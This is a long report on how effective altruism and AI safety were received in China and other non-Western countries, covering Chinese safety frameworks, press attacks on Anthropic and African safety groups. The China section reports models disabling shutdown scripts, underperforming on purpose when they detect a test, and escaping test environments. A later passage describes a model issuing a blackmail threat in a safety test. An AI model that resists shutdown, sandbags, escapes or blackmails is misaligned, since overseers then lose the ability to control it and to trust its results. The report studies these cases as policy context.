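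Concordia AI reports that the ministry's think tank then asked the firms to describe their safety teams and tests by 15 March 2025, and referred them to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those policies specify in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. METR helped to develop this approach, so an idea from the EA-linked network had reached Chinese industry within about two years. But the Chinese commitments put less weight on such thresholds than the commitments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Only three Chinese firms had joined the Seoul commitments by early 2025. Both sets of commitments are voluntary.

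Officials went further in describing the danger. Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which wrote three editions of an AI safety framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The table draws on Concordia AI, *The Straits Times*' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) and the framework's newest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

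| Date | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| January 2025 | TC260's draft plan for standards | Planned standards on loss of control and alignment |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI safety joined animal epidemics and cybersecurity among the risks to monitor |
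| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" became a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must be able to detect and block improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI shows signs of improving itself recursively, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control |

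TC260's Framework 3.0 also cites recent cases of models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The same kinds of behaviour alarm safety researchers in California. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, escaped from a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials can no longer treat the problem as purely American.

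China's leaders have also spoken about keeping control of AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control of AI in particular, but she doubts that China's leaders mean what alignment researchers mean by it. The day before Xi's speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal had described human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power.

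None of these plans puts safety first. TC260 calls innovation and development the foremost task in the same framework, and China still has no general AI law. The plans treat loss of control as possible enough to prepare for, which is a weaker position than Hubinger's estimate of a better than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade.

### What *anquan* covers

Chinese generally uses *anquan* (安全) for both "safety", meaning protection from accidents, and "security", meaning protection from enemies. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and their choices vary. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title of its framework, while the Peking University paper uses "security risks" in its title. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) calls a Chinese think tank's report an "AI Security White Paper". Ding used both words for a 2025 report, writing "Safety/Security".

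The Chinese government also uses the word *anquan* to refer to political control of information. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the *anquan* of their services, which in practice has mostly meant stopping chatbots from producing politically sensitive material. A large "AI safety team" at a Chinese company may therefore work mostly on keeping its model from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre, and do little or no testing of whether the model would deceive its developers.

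Framework 3.0 uses *anquan* in all these senses. TC260 lists risks that include attacks that trick a model into producing illegal information, models that hide their abilities from testers, and foreign export controls that could cut China off from chips. A Western safety researcher would immediately recognise models hiding their abilities as a safety risk, but would probably consider blocking illegal information to be censorship in many cases, and might support the export controls.

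The word "controllable" (可控) is similarly ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese official's promise of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI therefore does not show concern about the alignment problem unless it comes with more specific language, such as a reference to a model copying itself or resisting shutdown.

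The broad meaning also affects which policies count as safe. In December 2024 a researcher at a think tank close to China's security authorities published an essay on AI and national security. It covered misuse of AI to make weapons and the risk of scientific catastrophe, but it also treated developing more slowly than other countries as a risk in itself. For anyone who accepts that, a slowdown is not clearly the safer choice.

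*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", but this doesn't make Chinese concern about accidents insincere. English speakers also use "AI safety" loosely, and in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The double meaning may have helped Chinese scientists, because they could present loss of control as part of something the party already considered vital. In February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on public security, at which Xi discussed AI. The session grouped AI risks with disasters, food safety and cybersecurity. Scientists can therefore raise AI risk as a public security issue without appealing to concern for people in the distant future.

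Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, also gave a practical reason for AI safety. At Davos in January 2025, he said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence on a highway if the brakes don't work.

### What students and the public think

There are few public surveys on AI risk in China. In April 2024 Nick Corvino and a colleague, both affiliated with Peking University, surveyed just over 1,000 students, split about evenly between Peking University and Tsinghua. Almost four in five agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and about 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. About three in five thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated. But the students rated misaligned AI as the least likely of the possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters.

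So Yao's fears were not typical of students at his own university. They probably supported regulation more because of immediate harms, since surveillance worried them most. Their willingness to say so also suggests they were fairly candid, because surveillance is an awkward subject for a student in Beijing. However, the survey covers only two very selective universities, which don't represent the country as a whole.

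A broader Ipsos poll from the same year similarly found that 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos polls online in China, and its respondents there are more urban and better educated than the general population. Both surveys predate the break-ins and warnings of 2026, so they don't show how people reacted to them.

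### Replies to the calls to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but he also asked the US government to slow China's AI development. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. He expected these measures to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. He also wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

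Chinese officials responded differently to the two halves of the essay. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported that on 14 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. State newspapers were harsher. Guo was milder the next day, when he was asked about the wider warnings from American researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said that no single country or company could find the solution alone. Framework 3.0 had come out on the same day as his first answer.

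Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries agree on the need for safety but disagree about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He accepted that some of Amodei's measures had a legitimate basis in security and intellectual property, but said they would become trade competition if people judged them by how much they delayed China.

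Some Chinese AI engineers complained that a pause would be unfair. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can manage a pause, while those still building their careers can't. Ronny He of MiniMax asked why Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) collected these posts. They are the views of a few people at companies that were trying to catch up, who have an obvious interest in carrying on. But the complaint has some force, because a pause that freezes everyone in place favours whoever is ahead.

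In December Gao Wen, who had co-written the 2021 paper, rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what he and his colleagues feared in 2021. These restrictions would require identifying such systems in time, and Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they set.

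Gong Ke, who directs a national institute on AI strategy, told the same forum that evidence and markets should determine the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted mandatory reporting of accidents, as in aviation. Xi and Trump had agreed in September on a dialogue about AI risks and a system for notifying each other of incidents, but by December it was unclear whether the dialogue or the notification system was working.

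Some Chinese scientists want to develop AI more slowly. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, Zeng Yi gave an interview about superintelligence to a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily published it under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). Zeng argued that even a small mismatch between a superintelligent system's goals and human values could end in catastrophe. An official newspaper would be unlikely to print this argument if the party had forbidden it. Caution seems to have become harder to defend in China after Amodei, an American executive, combined it with a plan to keep China behind.

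### Home-grown concern and Western networks

One explanation for this concern is that Chinese people came to it independently. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that anyone might feel anxious about a technology that transforms the world beyond their control. Most of the statements it cites were speeches and articles in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they would have done little to impress foreigners. The order of events also fits this explanation. Huang wrote about superbrains in 2015, and in 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms, written by a committee that Xue chaired, that called for AI to remain under human control. Both came well before the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

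The other explanation is that the concern came through Western networks, some of which received money from effective altruists. Huang's group cited Bostrom and Amodei. TC260's scenario, in which an AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, closely follows an argument Bostrom made famous. CnAISDA imitated the British and American institutes, and its supporters had met foreign colleagues at events that EA-linked organisations helped arrange. Concordia AI brought some of the same speakers to Beijing.

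These explanations are compatible if the worry and the form it took had different causes. Chinese scientists would probably have worried about advanced AI anyway, as Turing and Wiener did. Without the Western writers they would have described the problem in other terms, and without Bletchley they would have had no foreign institute to copy. The meetings also gave them standing at home, since officials find it harder to dismiss a professor who has signed a statement with Hinton and Bengio. Scott Singer and colleagues describe this as the natural spread of an idea between political systems. One of them, Oliver Guest, works at a think tank that began as part of Rethink Priorities, so he was studying a network close to his own. This doesn't invalidate the interviews, but he may have noticed the influence of such meetings more readily than that of a committee in Beijing.

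Effective altruist money seems to have had a real but limited influence. It helped pay for organisations that brought scientists together and wrote statements for them to sign, but Chinese universities, state laboratories and ministries paid for most of the work inside China. Without Open Philanthropy, the scientists would probably have met later and less often, and CnAISDA might have taken longer to appear. It seems much less likely that the party would have left loss of control out of its plans permanently, especially after models began to break out of their test environments.

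National interest also explains much of the timing of officials' concern. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, observes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, but paid more attention as those models approached the frontier and China wanted other countries to trust them. This motive doesn't depend on longtermism or any theory about charity. In a Reuters report that The Standard ran, Brian Tse said that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks of AI but differ in how they frame and rank them. The September arguments with Amodei were about chips, market share and who writes the rules, and an American executive with no connection to effective altruism would have met the same objections.

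## China: press coverage of effective altruism and Anthropic in 2026

Effective altruists had published very little in Chinese by 2023, so most Chinese readers had no reason to form an opinion of them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's stock market launch and its dispute with the White House brought the movement into the news, and Chinese writers began to explain it at length. That November, a journalist went through the movement's history in an interview and called suspicions about its money a conspiracy theory, while a six-part series published two weeks later described effective altruism as a cult behind a company that wants power.

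Both accounts use 有效利他主义, the Chinese name Todd criticised in 2018. Effective altruists followed his advice to hold back, so many Chinese readers probably got their first impression of the movement from articles about Anthropic and its opponents in Washington.

### Who published the two accounts

The series, 起底Anthropic (roughly "Anthropic exposed"), comes from 心智观察所 ("Mind Observatory"), a WeChat account that signs its articles with its own name instead of an author's. The first part, *起底Anthropic（一）*, appeared on the Hong Kong news site HK01 and was written for 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The third part, *了不起的盖茨比* ("The Great Gatsby", 2026), came out three days later on Huxiu, a mainland business and technology site.

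Silicon Valley 101, a Chinese-language podcast, conducted the interview and posted an edited text on 5 November under its own account on the technology site TMTPost. The guest in this first half is Afra, a technology journalist. The hosts mention that she often visits effective altruist and rationalist organisations in the Bay Area and once held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. She therefore knows these communities well and has also benefited from an institution close to them.

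It's hard to say how many people read either account. Mind Observatory reached readers beyond its WeChat followers through HK01 and Huxiu, but this shows only that editors at those two outlets expected some interest.

Huxiu ran at least four articles linking Anthropic to effective altruism or the rationalists between mid-September and early December. Huxiu's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026) ("Abusing Claude is forbidden") came from a WeChat account whose writer thought nobody looked more like religious believers than Anthropic's own staff. According to Huxiu's summary of the article, Claude was given $4,000 to donate in an experiment and chose AI safety, animal welfare and global poverty, the same causes that effective altruists favour. Another account published an exposé of Anthropic in parts, the first of which had a very similar title. The second part, Huxiu's *Claude的“造魂者”遭遇数学系教皇的暴击* (2026), makes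 fun of the company's concern for its models' welfare. It mentions effective altruism mainly as part of the life story of Amanda Askell, the philosopher who wrote much of Claude's constitution.

### Anthropic's policies on China

Mind Observatory lists five things about Anthropic that it considers abnormal, beginning with how the company treats China. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in mainland China. It also refuses customers, wherever they are, if companies based in an unsupported country own more than half of them, directly or indirectly, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary can't use Claude either. HK01's instalment describes this rule accurately. When Anthropic announced the rule in September 2025, it named China and gave as one reason that governments like China's can compel firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Mind Observatory also accuses Anthropic of proudly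 hacking suspected Chinese users, but gives no example.

They then quote two essays by Dario Amodei. In "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, he hoped that AI might bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, he called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in whether the world would be unipolar or bipolar. Both quotations are genuine, but the first uses an ellipsis to skip a passage in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, keep chips from its adversaries, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. The cut removes the generous offer, but also the military and chip proposals, which would have alarmed Chinese readers most.

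Amodei also wrote in the DeepSeek essay that he didn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only to prevent it from gaining military dominance. Mind Observatory doesn't mention this. But a hospital in Shanghai can't buy Claude, so Chinese readers have some reason to doubt how much the distinction benefits them.

The series is right about what Anthropic wants, and Amodei had not softened his position by 2026. TMTPost's *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of his June essay on AI policy, which lists chip export controls and transparency laws among the measures that safety advocates such as Anthropic had been promoting. In September he asked the US government to do more to slow China down.

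The writers' explanation is less convincing. They argue that Anthropic must be following an ideology, because no ordinary software company would behave as it does. Nvidia supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested in it, yet Anthropic lobbied for tighter limits on the chips Nvidia can sell to China. In April 2025 it asked the US Commerce Department to watch even the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese buyers, and to make it possible to check where exported chips end up. In February and July 2026 it announced gifts of $20 million each to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

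An ordinary company could have done most of this for money. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would build better models if they had more chips, and it believes some of them train their models on Claude's outputs. It also wants to sell to the American government. Commercial motives can't fully explain the company's behaviour, since the ownership rule excludes paying customers, but they weaken the argument that only a strange creed could explain it.

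Even if Anthropic's motives are partly ideological, the ideology needn't come from effective altruism. The movement has some connection to export controls, since researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded, recommended controls on chipmaking equipment before the US government introduced its broad restrictions in October 2022. But many American politicians in both parties support these controls without any interest in charity or the far future, and Mind Observatory's writers themselves say that liberal internationalists and Republican hawks are defending the same American supremacy. A movement founded on equal concern for distant strangers also has no obvious reason to want one country ahead of another. To favour export controls, an effective altruist must also believe that AI would be more dangerous if the Chinese government controlled it.

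Chinese critics can make the objection without mentioning effective altruism. The introduction to TMTPost's translation of the June essay compares large AI companies to the East India Company, which began by trading spices and ended by governing much of India. It warns that compulsory safety tests could shut out start-ups and open-source developers. An editor's note calls Amodei's proposals unilateral protectionism and recommends cooperation through the United Nations. This position is close to the Chinese foreign ministry's and does not depend on any link between Anthropic's founders and effective altruism.

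### What the series took from English-language critics

Much of the rest of the series had already appeared in English. Near the start, it uses the phrase "the Anthropic knot" for the Amodei family's ties, which comes from a memo that circulated in the White House in September. The series calls this an internal White House memo, although the adviser who wrote it doesn't work there.

The charge that effective altruism is a cult predates Mind Observatory's article. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) made it in the British magazine Spiked in February 2026, after a newspaper profile of Askell. Émile Torres, Gebru's co-author on TESCREAL, repeated it in September in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). Torres calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation, and warns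 that the share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Mind Observatory's article, also prompted by the share sale, appeared two months later.

It also traces Anthropic's beliefs to Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. Gebru and Torres made a similar argument in 2024, and Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) compares the wish to transform humanity through technology with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists. The Chinese writers had many chances to encounter this idea, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they read Torres, whom they don't credit in the first part.

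Some of the material had reached Chinese readers in translation. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Huxiu published a Chinese version of "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", Ian Duncan's essay about the rationalist community. Duncan describes sexual relationships entangled with professional power, and a core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances that includes both the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate. He wants compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside supervision. Mind Observatory also dwells on sex parties in the Bay Area, citing American press reports, but its first instalment proposes no such remedies.

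In 2011 Geoff Anders, who later organised the first effective altruism summit, drew an enormous flowchart for improving the world. According to HK01's instalment, he planned to grow from a commune of two people to an organisation of more than 2,000, spread beneficial and possibly contagious ideologies, win elections and make harmful governments impossible. The last box is labelled "Done". HK01 admits that mainstream effective altruists dropped Anders after a scandal, but insists that the qualities he gave the movement survived. It gives no evidence connecting his chart with Anthropic, which other people founded ten years later.

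Huxiu's instalment is better informed, and its facts often count against the theory. The writers describe how, in December 2007, Karnofsky posed as an ordinary user of the website MetaFilter, asked for opinions about charity evaluators and then recommended GiveWell from another account without saying that he had founded it. GiveWell's board demoted him and docked his pay by $5,000. The account is true, and GiveWell lists the episode among its own mistakes. It's fair evidence about Karnofsky's judgement at the time.

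But the article also reports that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei at first had little patience with Yudkowsky, and that Karnofsky thanked Amodei for comments on his 2012 post explaining why he wouldn't fund Yudkowsky's institute. It would be unusual for a cult to give a polite hearing to a long attack on its leader, published on its own website, by someone who would later manage its funding.

### What the series added

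The comparison with occult groups in Vienna appears to be Mind Observatory's own. In the early twentieth century, Guido List and Jörg Lanz von Liebenfels preached Ariosophy, which mixed mysticism with the worship of an Aryan race. Lanz published a magazine called *Ostara* and in 1907 founded an order of "New Templars" in a ruined castle. Mind Observatory sees the same type of people in Berkeley a hundred years later, with their unusual diets, communal living, group therapy and contempt for the masses. It says that respectable Viennese professors found the men in white robes ridiculous, but that a ruling elite that has lost faith in its old ideas may turn to such groups. It compares Anthropic's rise to Ariosophy's alliance with Heinrich Himmler.

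Many harmless people have lived communally and avoided meat, so the likeness doesn't show that effective altruists share the Ariosophists' racism or will do comparable harm. The comparison makes more sense as part of a story about American decline. In this story, the Pentagon of the 1970s stayed ahead of the Soviet Union with transistors, factories and faith in science, but Washington has since lost its industry and now begs a sect in San Francisco for miracles. The writers portray Jensen Huang, who merely wants to sell chips to everyone, as a Chinese businessman whom the old establishment will never accept.

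They also refer to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, which any Chinese science fiction reader would recognise. In the novel, civilisations destroy any other they discover because none can be sure of another's intentions. The writers think Yudkowsky brought this logic to Silicon Valley. He argued that whoever first builds a safe and powerful AI might have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In 2023 he called for states to enforce a ban on large training runs, with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. The writers joke that the novel's hero at least faced real aliens. But whether Yudkowsky's danger is imaginary is disputed, and Chinese standards officials had described a version of it two months earlier.

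Critics in the United States and China now make opposite complaints about AI safety advocates with ties to effective altruism. David Sacks fears that they will make the United States less competitive, while Mind Observatory describes the movement as a means of keeping it ahead. Both sides can cite Anthropic, because Amodei wants to slow the industry down and to hold China back. Neither account fits the rest of the movement as well.

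### The Silicon Valley 101 interview

Afra divides the movement's history into four phases. In the first, effective altruists looked for measurable ways to save lives, such as distributing mosquito nets. From about 2015 they paid more attention to existential risk and future generations, and the movement received a lot of money. In the third phase, its reputation collapsed with FTX, at about the time ChatGPT got many more people interested in AI risk. In the current phase, the movement centres on AI safety and has become entangled with national security and Washington politics.

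This outline is fair, apart from Afra's doubtful suggestion that Bankman-Fried may have been one of the decisive causes of the turn to longtermism. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, three years before FTX existed, so he could only have added to a change already under way.

One host challenges her defense of her friends by asking about Kevin Bass's claim that METR's funding leads back to an Anthropic investor. She calls the claim a conspiracy theory and says that the movement's only agenda is to prevent AI from getting out of control, and that it has never hidden this. Her answer addresses the suggestion of a secret purpose but not conflicts of interest, which can exist even when everyone's purpose is known. METR's indirect funding from Jaan Tallinn is an example of such a conflict.

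Afra herself worries that a movement this rich may begin to decide which problems count as important instead of discovering them. She has seen traditional think tanks in Washington struggle to hire AI analysts because organisations funded by effective altruists offer young researchers good salaries and more freedom. In her experience, these organisations don't ask anyone to change their beliefs, but people who spend every day among safety researchers tend to be persuaded. She adds that someone who only watches the news might be persuaded by now too. These are one journalist's impressions, but they give Chinese readers a more believable account of the movement's influence than claims of brainwashing do.

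### AI safety work in China

In HK01's instalment, Mind Observatory's writers criticise Anthropic and its allies in Washington. The only people in China they criticise are popular bloggers who admire the company. The writers name no Chinese safety researcher or organisation, and they don't mention Concordia AI or Brian Tse. A writer who wanted to extend the attack could easily find material, since Tse's connection to EA Hong Kong is public.

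Such an attack could be much more serious in China than in the United States. The series calls the movement a 邪教 (*xiejiao*). The word is usually translated as "cult", but it is also the term in Chinese criminal law for banned sects, and people who organise one can go to prison. Unlike anyone at Anthropic, a student group in Shanghai might have to worry about that, particularly as foreign links had already caused trouble for the one at NYU Shanghai.

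A Chinese writer can call Yudkowsky's followers a doomsday sect, but would have to be careful about saying the same of everyone who fears losing control of AI, because Xi Jinping and the national standards committee have both voiced that fear.

Mind Observatory's November series mocks Anthropic's dread of AI, but in July the account took that fear seriously. Huxiu's *Anthropic的最新研究，真的说明Claude有内心世界吗？* (2026) reprints its July article about Anthropic's research on Claude's inner workings. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a standard test of whether it would resort to blackmail, and found signs inside the model that it had recognised the test before it answered. When they erased those signs, Claude made the threat. Mind Observatory thought this undermined existing safety tests, which may measure how well a model takes an exam rather than what it values. It complained that Anthropic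 had played down the danger and preferred to publicise the more charming idea that Claude has an inner life.

Hostility to Anthropic could still make safety work harder, even if no one mentions effective altruism. Amodei counts chip export controls among the policies of safety advocates, and a Chinese official who reads that may well conclude that "AI safety" is partly a name for holding China back. The broad meaning of *anquan* makes that conclusion easier to reach. Chinese researchers would then find it awkward to cite Anthropic's experiments or recommend its safety policy as a model, which a ministry's think tank recommended in early 2025.

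Senior scientists can still discuss the danger in public, as Gao Wen did at the Hong Kong forum in December, about two weeks after the series began. But he advises the government and has little to fear from a WeChat account. A young researcher who has held a foreign fellowship is more vulnerable, and might leave it off her CV.

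## India, Japan, Africa, Latin America and the Gulf

In the other non-Western countries considered here, people came across effective altruism in two largely unrelated ways. In the autumn of 2026, newspapers from Paraguay to Taiwan reported on the movement's quarrel with the Trump administration. Several years earlier, young researchers in Africa had begun organising their own AI safety programmes, in one case with money from Open Philanthropy.

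### Agency stories and reprints

On 27 September 2026 the Spanish news agency EFE released an explainer on effective altruism by Yáñez-Richards, its reporter in New York. Infobae and La Capital published it in Argentina, and ABC Color ran almost the same text in Paraguay. Yáñez-Richards describes a philosophical movement that came from British universities, won over Silicon Valley's elite, funded early AI safety work and then clashed with Trump. She quotes the Pentagon's slogan and Sankar's comparison with Marxism-Leninism. She gives pandemic prevention as an example of the movement's causes, but doesn't mention malaria, poverty or farmed animals, or that effective altruists send a great deal of money to poor countries.

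AFP's October explainer, which The Standard printed in Hong Kong, does cover poverty and animals. On 9 October the Taiwanese site Yam News published what looks like a Chinese rewrite of it, credited only to foreign news reports. The rewrite keeps AFP's order, from Singer's drowning child to Coxon's resignation, but omits the Trump administration's objections and the Amodeis' ties to Karnofsky, and with them most of the hostility to the movement. Its headline calls effective altruism the philosophical root of Silicon Valley's worries about AI. The Bolivian newspaper El Día made the same link in its headline *Detrás del temor a la IA hay una filosofía que pocos conocen* (2026), or "Behind the fear of AI is a philosophy few people know".

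Some of the imported commentary was friendlier. In India, the Hindustan Times ran The Economist's editorial on 2 October, and Infobae published it in Spanish the next day as *La idea más importante del siglo* (2026). The Economist thinks effective altruists have been impressively good at predicting AI's progress and are right that it puts humanity at risk. In Mexico, Vanguardia printed Singer's column defending the movement's charities.

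In the Gulf, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan retold a Washington Post column by Jason Willick in Arabic. According to Al Bayan, Willick thinks the movement means well but drives much of the panic about AI, and may help bring about the dangers it warns of. Al Bayan adds comments from seven other American news organisations without giving their authors or dates, so readers can't easily check them.

Khaleej Times in Dubai ran AFP's November story, in which effective altruists answer their critics. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that it would be false to say the movement is AI safety, because global health and development has for many years received much more money. The South African broadcaster eNCA also published the story, with a photo caption saying that Dario Amodei "now denies any link" to the movement. The caption is stronger than AFP's text, in which he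 distances himself from the movement.

The EFE and AFP stories, the Taiwanese rewrite and Al Bayan's article name no AI safety researchers or organisations in the countries where they ran. News agencies write one text for customers worldwide, so local editors would have had to add any local connection, and these editors added little. Their readers learned of the movement's bad reputation through American news about Americans.

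Original articles by Indian writers approached the subject differently. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, published on the news site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) propose a new camp in the debate, for people who think that AI may kill everyone and that the heads of AI companies may also be trying to fool the public. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody really knows how to make a sensible one. An Indian reader can share their suspicion that the executives are serving their own interests without having any opinion of effective altruism.

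Aakash Singh Rathore, who wrote *Will AI Murder Us All*, borrows from thinkers popular in the effective altruism movement. In a Hindustan Times interview, he cites Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually build every technology that is physically possible, including one that destroys them. He also uses the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a machine can be highly intelligent without being moral. But he supports it with the Buddhist and Gandhian idea that people grow morally through experience and vulnerability rather than intelligence. Todd had hoped that a Chinese author would draw on Mozi in a similar way.

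### ILINA in Kenya

Some of the African organisations that the news agencies left out have close ties to effective altruism. The best documented is the ILINA Program, which runs a seminar in Nairobi. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and a lecturer at Strathmore Law School, also in Nairobi. According to a profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, his research covers catastrophic AI risk, algorithmic discrimination and traditional African thought on the long-term future.

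Open Philanthropy recommended a $294,000 grant for Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates across English-speaking Africa. The grant record doesn't name ILINA, but the description fits it closely. If the fellowship was ILINA's, the programme had effective altruism's arguments, people and money from an early stage.

The ILINA Program advertised for applicants on the EA Forum in early 2024, after running a seminar and fellowship for two years. It offered work on animal welfare and on catastrophic risks, especially from AI and biology. The organisers described these as "large and neglected problems". They didn't name effective altruism, but effective altruists use size and neglect as two of their tests for any cause. Fellows received $3,500 for a project of about three months. Former participants had gone on to the Centre for the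 Governance of AI in Britain and to an African training programme for animal advocates.

The ILINA Program's recent material is mostly about AI and the law. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* is a call for projects on how African governments should regulate AI, what European law means for poorer countries, and how people could misuse AI for persuasion, surveillance or biological attacks. One topic is whistleblower protection. The law often protects an employee who reports a danger she reasonably believes in, but it's unclear what counts as reasonable when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. Effective altruism, longtermism and animals don't appear on the list.

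This doesn't prove that ILINA is hiding its origins, because the grant record was for people interested in building the movement, while the list of topics is for applicants who want to do legal research. The financial tie to the existential risk community also seems to have lasted. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* is an appeal for $12,000 stipends on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. The stipends were meant to help the programme keep up with other fellowships on existential risk from AI, and the money was to go through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

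ILINA's researchers have also criticised the field that supports them. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) complained that work on catastrophic AI risk dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe. They pointed out that Open Philanthropy, which they called by far the leading funder, was then seeking AI policy staff with a preference for specialists in the US, the EU, Britain and China.

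They argued that poorer countries could affect the outcome in several ways:

- Companies may train dangerous models in data centres or on supercomputers in these countries, so local regulation would matter. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
- Developers there can modify powerful models that companies release openly.
- Companies hire workers there to rate the answers of AI models, and use the ratings in training.
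- Their governments can change international rules, as they did when they argued that public health should come before patents.

The example of India's supercomputers is out of date, since companies now train the leading models with far more computing power than those machines had. But the general point became stronger in May 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. If companies train frontier models in the Emirates, the Emirati government will have a say in how safely they do it.

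Officials and policy researchers seem to have accepted ILINA readily. In February 2026 it helped to run a session at India's AI summit, where Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, told the organisers that their work was important. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) recommended that a new council on AI, backed by an alliance of 40 African countries, build on hubs such as ILINA. Abungu was recommending his own programme, so Thigo's appearance is the better evidence. However, Thigo may not have known about the Open Philanthropy grant, and his friendly remark on the panel was not a statement of government policy.

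### Other African groups

AI safety in Africa doesn't depend entirely on effective altruists. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance lead an African hub for AI safety, peace and security. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* names two public funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office, so the hub still depends on foreign money, but from governments. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* quotes a senior official in Britain's technology department who hoped the hub would become a centre of gravity for African research. The hub works on disinformation and other harms that African governments already face, and plans a university course.

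Smaller groups have much less money. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* is a funding appeal from volunteers who taught the basics of AI safety to 40 people from six countries in 2025. Twenty-two finished the course, and some began projects that the group couldn't afford to continue. Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* describes a new organisation's plan to publish its ideas on the EA Forum and look for its first funders at the effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026. The conference took place a few weeks after the White House memo began to circulate. Someone starting an AI safety group in Africa evidently still saw effective altruism as a good place to find money.

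Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $653,072 to a group called Tlön to translate and distribute material on AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database. Readers who come for one of these subjects will easily find the others, so such translations can spread the Western association between AI safety and effective altruism to other countries.

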